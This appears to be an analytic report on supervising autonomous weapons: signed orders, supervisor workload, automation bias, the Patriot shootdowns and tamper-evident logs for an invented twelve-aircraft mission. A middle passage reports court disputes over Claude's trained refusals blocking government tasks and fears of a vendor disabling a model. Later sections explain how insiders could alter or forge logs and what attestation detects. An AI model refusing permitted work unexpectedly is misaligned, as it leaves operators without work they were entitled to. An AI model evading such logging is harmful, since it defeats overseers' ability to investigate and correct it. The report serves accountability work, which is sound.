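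The new signatures are much longer. ML-DSA-65, which Campbell chooses for uncrewed aircraft, produces signatures of 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme. At 9,600 bits per second, the longer signature takes about 2.8 seconds to send and the shorter one about 0.05. If the supervisor's stop order carried the new signature, it would take effect about 20.7 seconds after the aircraft selected its target, instead of 18, which would be too late to stop the weapon's release at 20 seconds.

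Campbell would therefore use MACs for routine sensor messages and signatures for reports that might support a targeting decision or a later review. The same division works for orders. Officers can sign the mission package before launch, when a three-second delay doesn't matter, and MACs can protect the live orders.

For signing software, the agency's timetable specifies schemes that use one-time keys. Reusing a key could let an enemy forge a signature, so the signer has to keep a perfect record of which keys it has used. Campbell considers this too risky for sensors that sign reports in the field and may lose power, but suitable for software that technicians sign at headquarters. The aircraft would only check those signatures, so losing power would not corrupt the record. Because researchers may later find a weakness in any scheme, a reviewer should also ask how the program would replace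 the algorithm in aircraft already fielded.

### Who controls the software

An aircraft can verify every order and still respond badly because of how its software was built. A company that trains a target-recognition model influences which vehicles the model will accept as targets, and an update can change those vehicles even if the mission order stays the same. A signature on the update shows who released it, but not how the software behaves. The manufacturer should therefore sign to identify the version, and the department should add its own signature only after testing it. This would also fit the White House's June order, which bars companies from making material changes without approval.

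A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, made this a legal question. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. The Pentagon had used a version of Claude called Claude Gov since March 2025 under terms prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn it asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

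President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

The government's main argument was about control. A memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Michael also objected that the company wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. For a weapon, that would add an approver outside the chain of command, and a 20-second countdown would not leave enough time for the call.

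On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and could not see what users asked it. The usage limits were enforceable only by contract, not by technical means. To change the model, Anthropic had to deliver a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test first. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond those limits.

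By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its distrust of the company. Lin concluded in the order that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Lin also noted that, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed the company that "we are very close here" on a contract.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. These had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also made the department doubt that the model would work when needed.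 Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make operations fail. The majority rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

The California order describes two incidents that seem to match the majority's concerns, but its account makes both look less serious. The ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The disagreement over the operation began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier, and Anthropic's chief executive later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

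The wording of the two laws explains part of the split. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the broader law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argued that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

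Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) advises AI companies to treat the dispute as a warning about government contracts in general.

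On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

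The two rulings concern different risks for a weapon program. Lin's findings resolve the concern about a remote switch, at least for Claude Gov as the department had installed it, but not the majority's concern about behaviour that a company trains into a model before delivery. Testing can find many unwanted refusals, but nobody can try every order in every situation. The government conceded that other companies' models are black boxes too, so replacing one supplier doesn't remove that risk. The department may still prefer a supplier that accepts its terms, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose one.

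*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) suggests ways to reduce dependence on any single supplier. The military would keep to a fixed version of the model, retain the right to return to an earlier one, and hold its own records. Its own software, not the supplier's, would contain the rules on what the model's output may trigger. Wei and Shu propose asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Their framework is conceptual, but it is easy to ask a program office this question. The office should be able to name the replacement model and say when the system was last tested with it.

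They would also prohibit a model's output from directly triggering the use of force. For the twelve aircraft, that would mean a human must approve every strike.

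## Staffing and carrying out human-on-the-loop duties

If the twelve aircraft may attack unless someone stops them, their supervisor has to spot one bad engagement among many good ones and stop it within seconds. That work involves six duties, and U.S. Senator Kelly's bill would support five of them.

| Duty | In the invented mission | Support in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Know the mission and the system's limits before launch | Read the mission order and learn which objects the software confuses with radar vehicles | Training in the context in which the weapon operates |
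| Watch the right indicators | Follow each aircraft's position, link and next target | Enough information about the weapon's status and decision logic |
| Recognise a departure from the bounds | Notice that a "radar vehicle" is a lorry | Regular checks that operators can identify targets by hand |
| Intervene in time | Send a stop order before the weapon leaves the aircraft | A way to intervene in or end the use of force |
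| Hand over to a relief | Explain what each aircraft is doing | None |
| Report concerns | Tell someone that false alarms are hiding real ones | A way to report without fear of reprisal |

A weapon's limits are harder to learn when its software was trained on examples instead of following written rules. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that such software can perform much worse in unfamiliar surroundings, even when a person would consider the change irrelevant. Their example is a targeting model trained on forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An average accuracy score is therefore of little use to a supervisor, who would learn more from a list of the terrain and weather in which the software was tested.

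Nobody can follow twelve video feeds at once. A few numbers for each aircraft are easier to watch, such as its distance from the boundary, the age of its last message and the seconds left before it releases a weapon. With many aircraft, even these become a lot to watch. Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years, notes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation often leaves operators with less to do from moment to moment but more status indicators to monitor.

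To recognise a departure from the bounds, a supervisor has to perceive what is there, understand what it means and project what will happen next. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* takes these three levels from research on situational awareness. In the invented mission, the supervisor might see a vehicle with a mast, realise that it belongs to a mobile phone company, and work out that the aircraft will attack it in 12 seconds.

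The bill's checks on manual target identification are meant to keep missions going when autonomous systems fail. They would also help supervisors, because someone who cannot identify a radar vehicle unaided is unlikely to notice when the software has picked the wrong one.

A handover is dangerous if each person thinks the other is in charge. For the twelve aircraft, a safe rule is to hold fire until the new supervisor confirms at the console that they have taken over. A gun defending a base cannot stop firing at every change of shift, so its outgoing supervisor should stay until the relief confirms. The relief also needs to know what the display may not show, such as that a bus left the area five minutes ago and may return.

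The bill's reporting clause covers a weapon's reliability and the adequacy of its interface but does not mention staffing, so a supervisor with too many aircraft might have to report the problem as a fault in the interface. Reports also achieve little unless someone has to answer them. In 1992 Hawley warned Army developers about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, but by his account the warning had no effect. In 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

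### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use a simple formula to estimate how many machines one person can handle:

number of machines = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to check it and give it any instructions. Suppose each aircraft can go 4 minutes without attention and each check takes 30 seconds. While one aircraft flies unattended for 4 minutes, the supervisor can check eight others, so one supervisor can handle 1 + 240 ÷ 30 = 9 aircraft.

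Twelve aircraft are therefore too many. One round of checks would take 12 × 30 seconds, or 6 minutes, and each aircraft would go 5.5 minutes without attention, 1.5 minutes longer than it should. At any moment, about three of the twelve would be overdue for a check. The commander could add a second supervisor and give each one six aircraft. Engineers could also shorten each check to 21 seconds or build aircraft that can safely go 5.5 minutes without attention.

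Even nine is optimistic, because a supervisor with nine aircraft would spend every second on checks, with no time to use the radio or think. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to remember what each aircraft was doing. If that adds 10 seconds to each check, the number falls to seven.

A bigger problem is that aircraft do not take turns. The next table assumes that each one needs attention at random, after 4 minutes on average, and that the supervisor deals with requests in order. Checks still average 30 seconds but vary in length. (Both times follow an exponential distribution, a standard assumption in the mathematics of queues.)

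| Aircraft per supervisor | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% | 12 seconds |
| 6 | 61% | 25 seconds |
| 9 | 83% | 57 seconds |
| 12 | 95% | 110 seconds |

With nine aircraft, one that needs attention waits almost a minute on average, but the weapon in the earlier veto example leaves the aircraft after 20 seconds. Designers can move strike alerts to the front of the queue, but if two arrive together, the supervisor could still stop only the first strike. Real alarms also cluster more than random ones, as in the earlier cloud bank example. A reviewer should ask whether the program office measured its neglect and interaction times on a quiet day or during the busiest minutes of an exercise.

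Field exercises by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seem to suggest otherwise. In its OFFSET programme, which ended in 2021, one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots around a mock town. The commander gave orders to whole groups, such as to surround a building, and the machines worked out the details, so one order could direct dozens of them.

Researchers who tracked the commander's workload found that it repeatedly passed their threshold for overload, though only for a few minutes at a time. That may be tolerable when moving robots around, but three minutes is long enough for nine 20-second countdowns. The robots carried no live weapons, so the commander did not have to judge real strikes. The exercises are good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but not that one person can veto its attacks.

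### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human on the loop. Both shootdowns happened during the invasion of Iraq.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first. A Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the jet did not answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the airmen. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard.

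The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but not the threats from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them identify the jet.

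Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, puts the time available in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds. The British inquiry's figure of about a minute is more reliable because the inquiry had witness statements and the jet's data recorder. A minute gave the crew some time to question the computer, but their training gave them little reason to.

After the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot's launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. According to Hawley, this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed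 it, killing the pilot.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because they agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch. Central Command's summary did not explain why all three made the same mistake. Hawley's account offers a cause, though he published it 14 years after the event. In both accounts, a second check that should have protected the jet either did nothing or made things worse.

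The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war its crews were fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software misclassified one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would raise about 41 false alerts and nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alert would then be wrong about four times in five.

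The same automation also worked well against real missiles. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and no attacking ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board still recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

These cases are strong evidence that a person at the console may add little protection if the Army has taught them to trust the machine. They are weaker evidence of how often supervision fails, because nobody counted the times an operator correctly held fire. In the Tornado case, the crew launched the missile themselves, which is closer to wrongly approving an attack than to failing to veto one.

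### Experiments on trusting a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. It leads to errors of commission, such as following wrong advice, and errors of omission, such as failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Errors of omission are more dangerous when a human is on the loop, because the weapon attacks if the supervisor does nothing.

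Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for errors of commission. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, were told it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

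People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make supervisors more willing to follow a machine, although the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right, which gives some support to the bill's manual checks.

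However, the participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, when guessing would have given 2.5. Following advice is more reasonable for someone who is guessing than for a trained operator.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all the easier AI rounds, including those in which the advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

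Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The public responded almost the same way in both cases. Cadets therefore seem able to use information about a system's test record, which is a good reason to give supervisors that information before launch.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but that figure probably overstates distrust. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519 rounds. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include nearly all of these rounds, even those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

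The experiment does not show that West Point's training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, the cadets took the test three years after the public did, and they were better at the task from the start. Neither experiment measured errors of omission. Participants saw one aircraft at a time and gave their own answer before getting any advice, which may have protected them from bias. By contrast, a supervisor of twelve aircraft sees the software's choice first and has seconds to object, with lives at stake.

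### Keeping supervisors alert and skilled

After the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army's researchers how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people who monitor automated systems to stay vigilant for long periods, and he found that operators who have been out of the loop are slower to notice trouble and act on it.

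More reliable software can make supervisors less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a weapon proposes five bad engagements in every 1,000 and its supervisor catches 80% of them, so one gets through. Engineers then reduce the bad proposals to one in 1,000, but the supervisor grows complacent and catches only 30%. On average, 0.7 bad engagements per 1,000 now get through, so an 80% cut in bad proposals has reduced the bad engagements that get through by only 30%.

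Short shifts help with boredom, and a 30-minute search is easier to watch than a day of air defence. Commanders could also borrow a method from airport security, where software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. For an autonomous weapon, the fake should exist only on the display and always be a target the supervisor ought to reject, so that the correct response is a stop order that affects no real aircraft. Too many fakes would add to the workload, so the method suits long, quiet watches better than the invented mission.

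Kelly's bill would require formal training programmes with separate tracks for operators, commanders and supervisors. Supervisors would need certification in working with autonomous systems, not just in operating them, and would have to practise under jamming and without satellite navigation. They would also have to retrain when the software changed. Retraining matters because an update can change which mistakes the weapon makes and leave an experienced supervisor watching for the old ones.

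The bill does not set a number of hours or a pass mark, and the Army's experience with Patriot shows that a certificate can be a poor guide to a crew's skill. Before 2003, crews qualified largely by performing rote drills. After the shootdowns, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training time had not increased substantially, that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient, and that operators still made similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script.

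A reviewer should therefore examine the content of the training exercises. Supervisors learn to agree with the software if it is right in every exercise, but if it is wrong half the time, they learn to object constantly and may stop good engagements in combat. Exercises should include difficult cases where the software is right and others where it is wrong, and instructors should record how often each supervisor stops good engagements as well as bad ones. The program office also needs to keep trained supervisors in the job long enough to use what they have learned.

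### Whether supervisors are there to take the blame

Some critics argue that a human on the loop mainly serves to take the blame for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented. They call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The F/A-18 case gives this charge some support. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not ending the engagement after the launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. But a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. In the Tornado case, American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators had found no negligence and that nobody had faced charges or discipline.

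The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, which was more useful than looking for someone to blame. They included the computer's broad criteria for identifying missiles, the crew's training and the jet's faulty transponder. None was a breach of the rules by the crew. Ding (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about four US military cases, including the Patriot shootdowns. He argues that software decisions by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk of accidents, although human error also played a part.

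Another of Ding's cases shows that overriding the machine more often does not necessarily make a supervisor better. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. To judge when to override, supervisors need a display that shows them reasons to doubt a particular classification.

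The reply to the critics is that better training, staffing and displays can make supervision a duty people can perform. ARI proposes adding a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation and an attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. It bases this partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. The drivers needed at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of the road, and gained little after seven.

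ARI's five-second minimum is a weak safeguard for the invented mission, in which the supervisor needs 18 seconds to stop an attack. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about twelve times that minimum. ARI accepts that time alone is not enough, but a low legal minimum could become what program offices design to. A better rule would base each weapon's minimum on how long trained supervisors need in realistic trials.

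The reply is convincing when a trained supervisor has a working link, enough time and only one doubtful target to judge. It is much weaker for a gun that fires within seconds or for twelve aircraft that all find targets at once, because training cannot make up for a lack of time. Before launch, the commander should therefore write down which failures the supervisor can realistically prevent. For each of the other failures, the order should name either the trigger that will stop the attack or the person who accepted the risk that nothing would stop it.

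## Keeping records that cannot be altered unnoticed

If one of the twelve aircraft strikes a bus, investigators need to know whether the software misjudged it, someone widened the bounds, or a stop order arrived too late. They can tell these apart only if the aircraft and the supervisor's console recorded enough and nobody has secretly changed the records since.

### What to record

| Record | In the invented mission | What it helps to settle |
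|---|---|---|
| Mission order and every change to it | The 4 km², the 30 minutes, and who altered either | Whether the strike was within bounds |
| Software and model version | The exact target-recognition file each aircraft loaded | Whether testers had examined that version |
| Sensor inputs | The images, radar returns and radio signals behind each decision | What the software had to work with |
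| Candidate targets and scores | Every vehicle considered, including the rejected ones | Whether an aircraft kept looking until one score passed |
| Triggers | Each reading and threshold, even if the trigger did not fire | Whether a trigger missed something |
| Commands received | Each order, its sender, and whether the aircraft accepted it | Whether a stop order arrived in time |
| What the human saw and did | The supervisor's screen and every key press | Whether a trained person could have caught the error |

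The log needs to record trigger readings as well as halts. If it recorded only halts, a working trigger whose halt condition was never met would look the same as one that somebody had switched off.

The clocks also have to agree. Suppose the timestamp for the supervisor pressing stop in the console's log is four seconds earlier than the timestamp for the weapon's release in the aircraft's log. If the two clocks may differ by up to five seconds, investigators cannot tell which came first.

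The supervisor's part is the hardest to record, because a human on the loop lets an attack proceed by doing nothing. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) works through a sample log for a small drone, which can include the command to go left, but no technical system can record that the pilot wanted to go left. Similarly, the log has no entry from the supervisor whether they judged the target correctly or never noticed the alert. Designers can narrow the possibilities by recording which alerts the screen displayed, whether the supervisor opened the picture, and what the supervisor was saying on the radio.

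### What the bills would require

The record-keeping clause of Senator Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate covers "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", but only as far as practicable.

The U.S. Senate's HALO Act uses nearly the same words without that qualification, and adds the actions of the designated commander. It would also require senior officials to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that it provides "secure logging to enable traceability". This is the closest either bill comes to protecting records from alteration, but "secure" is not defined, and the check would not cover the semi-autonomous and defensive weapons that the Act exempts from senior review.

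Neither Kelly's list nor the HALO Act's includes the software version, the triggers or the supervisor's screen. "Human operator actions" covers a key press but not the on-screen information that prompted it. A contract for the twelve aircraft should therefore name each item in the table.

### Chaining the entries

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

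To chain a log, the aircraft hashes each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose entry 9,000 in aircraft 7's log gives a vehicle a confidence score of 0.91, which is below the threshold for attack. If somebody later changes the score to 0.96 to make the strike look justified, the entry no longer matches its hash. If they replace that hash too, entry 9,001 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

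But hash functions are public, so the editor can recalculate every hash from entry 9,000 onwards. Aircraft 7 writes 18,000 entries in the mission, and a laptop could rehash the second half in well under a second. The chain would then be consistent despite containing a false score, so it needs something that the editor cannot recalculate.

One way to make changes to a log detectable is to use a secret key. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes a method from the late 1990s in which the machine uses the key to add an authentication tag to each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. An enemy who captures an aircraft in the twentieth minute gets the key for entries from then on, but cannot work backwards to the keys for the 12,000 entries already written. Headquarters keeps a copy of the starting key, so it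 can recalculate all the later keys and check every tag.

Anyone at headquarters with the starting key can also forge the whole log. The method therefore protects the record against an enemy, but not against an official or contractor who wants to hide a mistake.

To guard against insiders, an outside party should hold a signed copy of the log's latest hash, called an external anchor. This 32-byte hash depends on every entry up to that point. If an insider rewrites any of those entries, the log's hash will no longer match the outside copy, which the insider cannot change.

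Each aircraft could send its latest hash to the console every ten seconds in a 90-byte message. These messages would use 9% of the slow 9,600-bit-per-second link from the earlier examples. The console could add the long signature on the ground and pass the hashes to an outside body such as the Defense Department's inspector general. Without the tags, entries written since the last copy, up to 100 per aircraft, could be altered unnoticed. Jamming would increase that number by delaying the next copy.

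Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes. If the enemy shoots down aircraft 7, its entries are lost, but some of its hashes survive in the logs of the other eleven. An entry that contains another aircraft's hash must have been written after that hash, which helps investigators order events when the clocks disagree.

### Proving one entry with 18 hashes

Twelve aircraft that each write ten log entries a second for 30 minutes produce 216,000 entries. If a ground computer chained them all together, an inspector checking one entry, such as the one for a weapon's release, would need every later link in the chain. For an entry picked at random, that is about 108,000 hashes on average, or 3.5 megabytes.

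This takes much less work with a Merkle tree. The ground computer hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left at the top. A change to any entry changes every hash above it, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, so the top hash can serve as the anchor for the whole mission.

To check the release entry, the inspector:

1. hashes the entry
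2. combines the result with the hash beside it in the tree, and hashes the two together
3. repeats the second step at each level up to the top
4. compares the final result with the signed top hash

The log needs 18 levels of pairing, which can hold 262,144 entries, because 17 could hold only 131,072. The inspector therefore needs at most 18 neighbouring hashes of 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes in total. These would take half a second to arrive over the slow link, compared with 48 minutes for the 3.5 megabytes.

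Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted these trees to logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that one event was present, while a plain chain might need 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, more than the 120 a second that the twelve aircraft would produce together.

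The design can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. This exposes a record-keeper who keeps one version for investigators and another for Congress, but only if the people who hold copies of the top hash compare them.

Someone also has to check the logs. As Crosby and Wallach point out, a record-keeper who knows that nobody will examine part of a log can alter it freely. If inspectors checked one mission in ten at random, someone who altered a single log would have a 90% chance of going undetected, and someone who altered 20 would have a 12% chance. Since a single altered log may be the important one, inspectors should check every mission that included a strike.

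### Why "immutable" promises too much

Whoever holds the disk can wipe such a log, though suppliers often describe these logs as immutable. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one, and that prevention requires write-once hardware or a paper printout. Even detection requires somebody to expect the log, so hashing the entries achieves little if a program office can lose the only copy without having to explain why.

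"Immutable" is especially common in descriptions of blockchains, which are chained logs with copies on many computers. A draft of *Blockchain Technology Overview*, from the US standards agency NIST, used the word, but more recently NIST (2026) described blockchains as "tamper-evident and tamper-resistant". If one organisation runs all the computers, it can still replace the chain. For the twelve aircraft, a blockchain run entirely by the department would therefore protect the record less well than one hash kept in an outsider's safe.

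*Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes putting an append-only ledger in a "black box" on the drone. The box would store all the sensor data with times and sources, along with the drone's response to each input. These are the right things to record, but the proposal also makes the box the drone's command centre. A separate recorder would be safer, because a fault in the combined box could both cause a bad strike and corrupt the record of it.

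### What an intact chain does not prove

A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the software mistakes a lorry for a radar vehicle, the log will record a radar vehicle and every hash will be correct. An intruder who controls the aircraft can also write false entries from that point on. Kelsey warned, in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that such logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy at the time of writing.

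An intact chain also does not show that the aircraft recorded everything, because an entry that was never written leaves no broken link. Writing entries at a fixed rate helps. Each aircraft should produce 18,000 entries in 30 minutes, so a total of 17,400 would reveal a missing minute. But an entry can arrive on time and still omit an important fact. Investigators can check the log against a second recorder wired directly to the weapon-release circuit, and against a count of the weapons left on each aircraft after it lands.

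Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares a signed software log to a logbook that the crew write themselves. The log could name the approved target-recognition model even though somebody had loaded another one. Because the software that wrote the log is part of the system under suspicion, a valid signature does not prove which model was loaded.

Sokolov's remedy uses a separate security chip. As the system starts, the chip accumulates hashes of the software that loads, which should include the model. It later signs a statement that combines these hashes with a hash of the action record and a fresh random number from the checker. The checker compares the software hashes with those of the approved version.

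In a trial with a software imitation of the chip, the checker accepted an unaltered system, flagged a changed model measurement and a replayed statement, and rejected a forged action record. The trial used a stand-in value instead of measuring a real model, so it shows that the steps work together but does not show that a real chip would resist an attacker. The method also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and it cannot show that the vehicle in the picture was a radar.

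### Decision logic and neural networks

A conventional program can supply the "decision logic" that both bills call for. A Phalanx fires at objects whose speed and angle fall within set limits, so the readings and the limits explain the shot. A neural network has no comparable rule to copy into a log. It combines the pixels of an image with millions of learned numbers to produce a score, so the log can show that the score was 0.97 but not why.

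The directive's clause about technology that personnel can audit and explain was new in 2023. Scharre links it to the spread of deep learning since 2012, and notes that such systems are often opaque and hard to explain.

Some software also logs a written explanation of the score, or a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Either one is produced by a further calculation, and the result can be plausible but wrong. The log might contain the explanation "vehicle with radar mast" when the score depended on tyre tracks that happened to be common in the training pictures.

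If the log contains the exact image and identifies the exact model, investigators can learn more by changing the image and running the model again. For example, they can remove the mast from the picture. If the score stays at 0.97, the mast was probably not the reason for it. This test can rule out a convenient explanation, though it won't fully explain the decision.

Even a rerun may not match the original. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and Sokolov notes that processors working in parallel can change that order. A score of 0.9501 in the air might come out as 0.9499 on the ground, below the 0.95 threshold. Models whose output is partly random can vary far more, unless the log also contains the state of the random-number generator. The aircraft should therefore record the original scores as well as the inputs.

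The log should also keep images at the quality the model received, at least for every candidate target. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) suggests that robots record sampled and compressed camera images. Those are good enough for a person to see what happened, but the model might score a compressed copy differently from the original.

If the model runs on a supplier's server, the department may not have these records. Wei and Shu call this "audit asymmetry", where the user sees an answer but may be unable to work out why the supplier's system suppressed or changed it. They propose that the military's own software log the model and version, the prompts, the rules triggered, the human interventions and the outcome.

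### Weapons that destroy their own recorder

A loitering munition such as the Switchblade 600 destroys its recorder on impact, so it has to transmit any record before then. At 500 bytes an entry, the text log for all twelve aircraft would total 108 megabytes and take 25 hours to send over the slow link.

Designers therefore have to choose what to send. A 500-byte summary of a proposed strike takes about 0.4 seconds to send and could include the target's position and score, the model version, the trigger readings and the latest hash. The console can store any picture the supervisor saw, since it has already reached the ground.

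*Towards Improving Validation, Verification, Crash Investigations, and Event Reconstruction of Flight-Critical Systems* (2009) recommends making the level of detail in logs adjustable, so that logging does not fill the downlink or drain the power supply. But a crew could turn the detail down before a doubtful strike. The weapon should therefore have a minimum logging level that nobody can switch off in flight, and should record every change to the logging level above that minimum.

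Jamming makes the problem worse for weapons that finish an attack alone. If the link fails 40 seconds before impact, the last 400 log entries are destroyed with the weapon, and they cover the part of the attack that no human was watching. A nearby aircraft might collect the entries over a short-range link before impact, or at least film the strike. An armoured memory unit might survive, but the department would have to recover it from enemy territory.

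Sometimes none of this will be possible, and the commander should know that before launch. If civilians may be near the target, that is a reason to choose a different weapon.

### Secrecy and retention

An enemy who recovered a readable log would learn how the aircraft search and what score they need before attacking. The entries on rejected candidates would be especially useful, because they show which objects nearly passed as radar vehicles and could help the enemy build better decoys.

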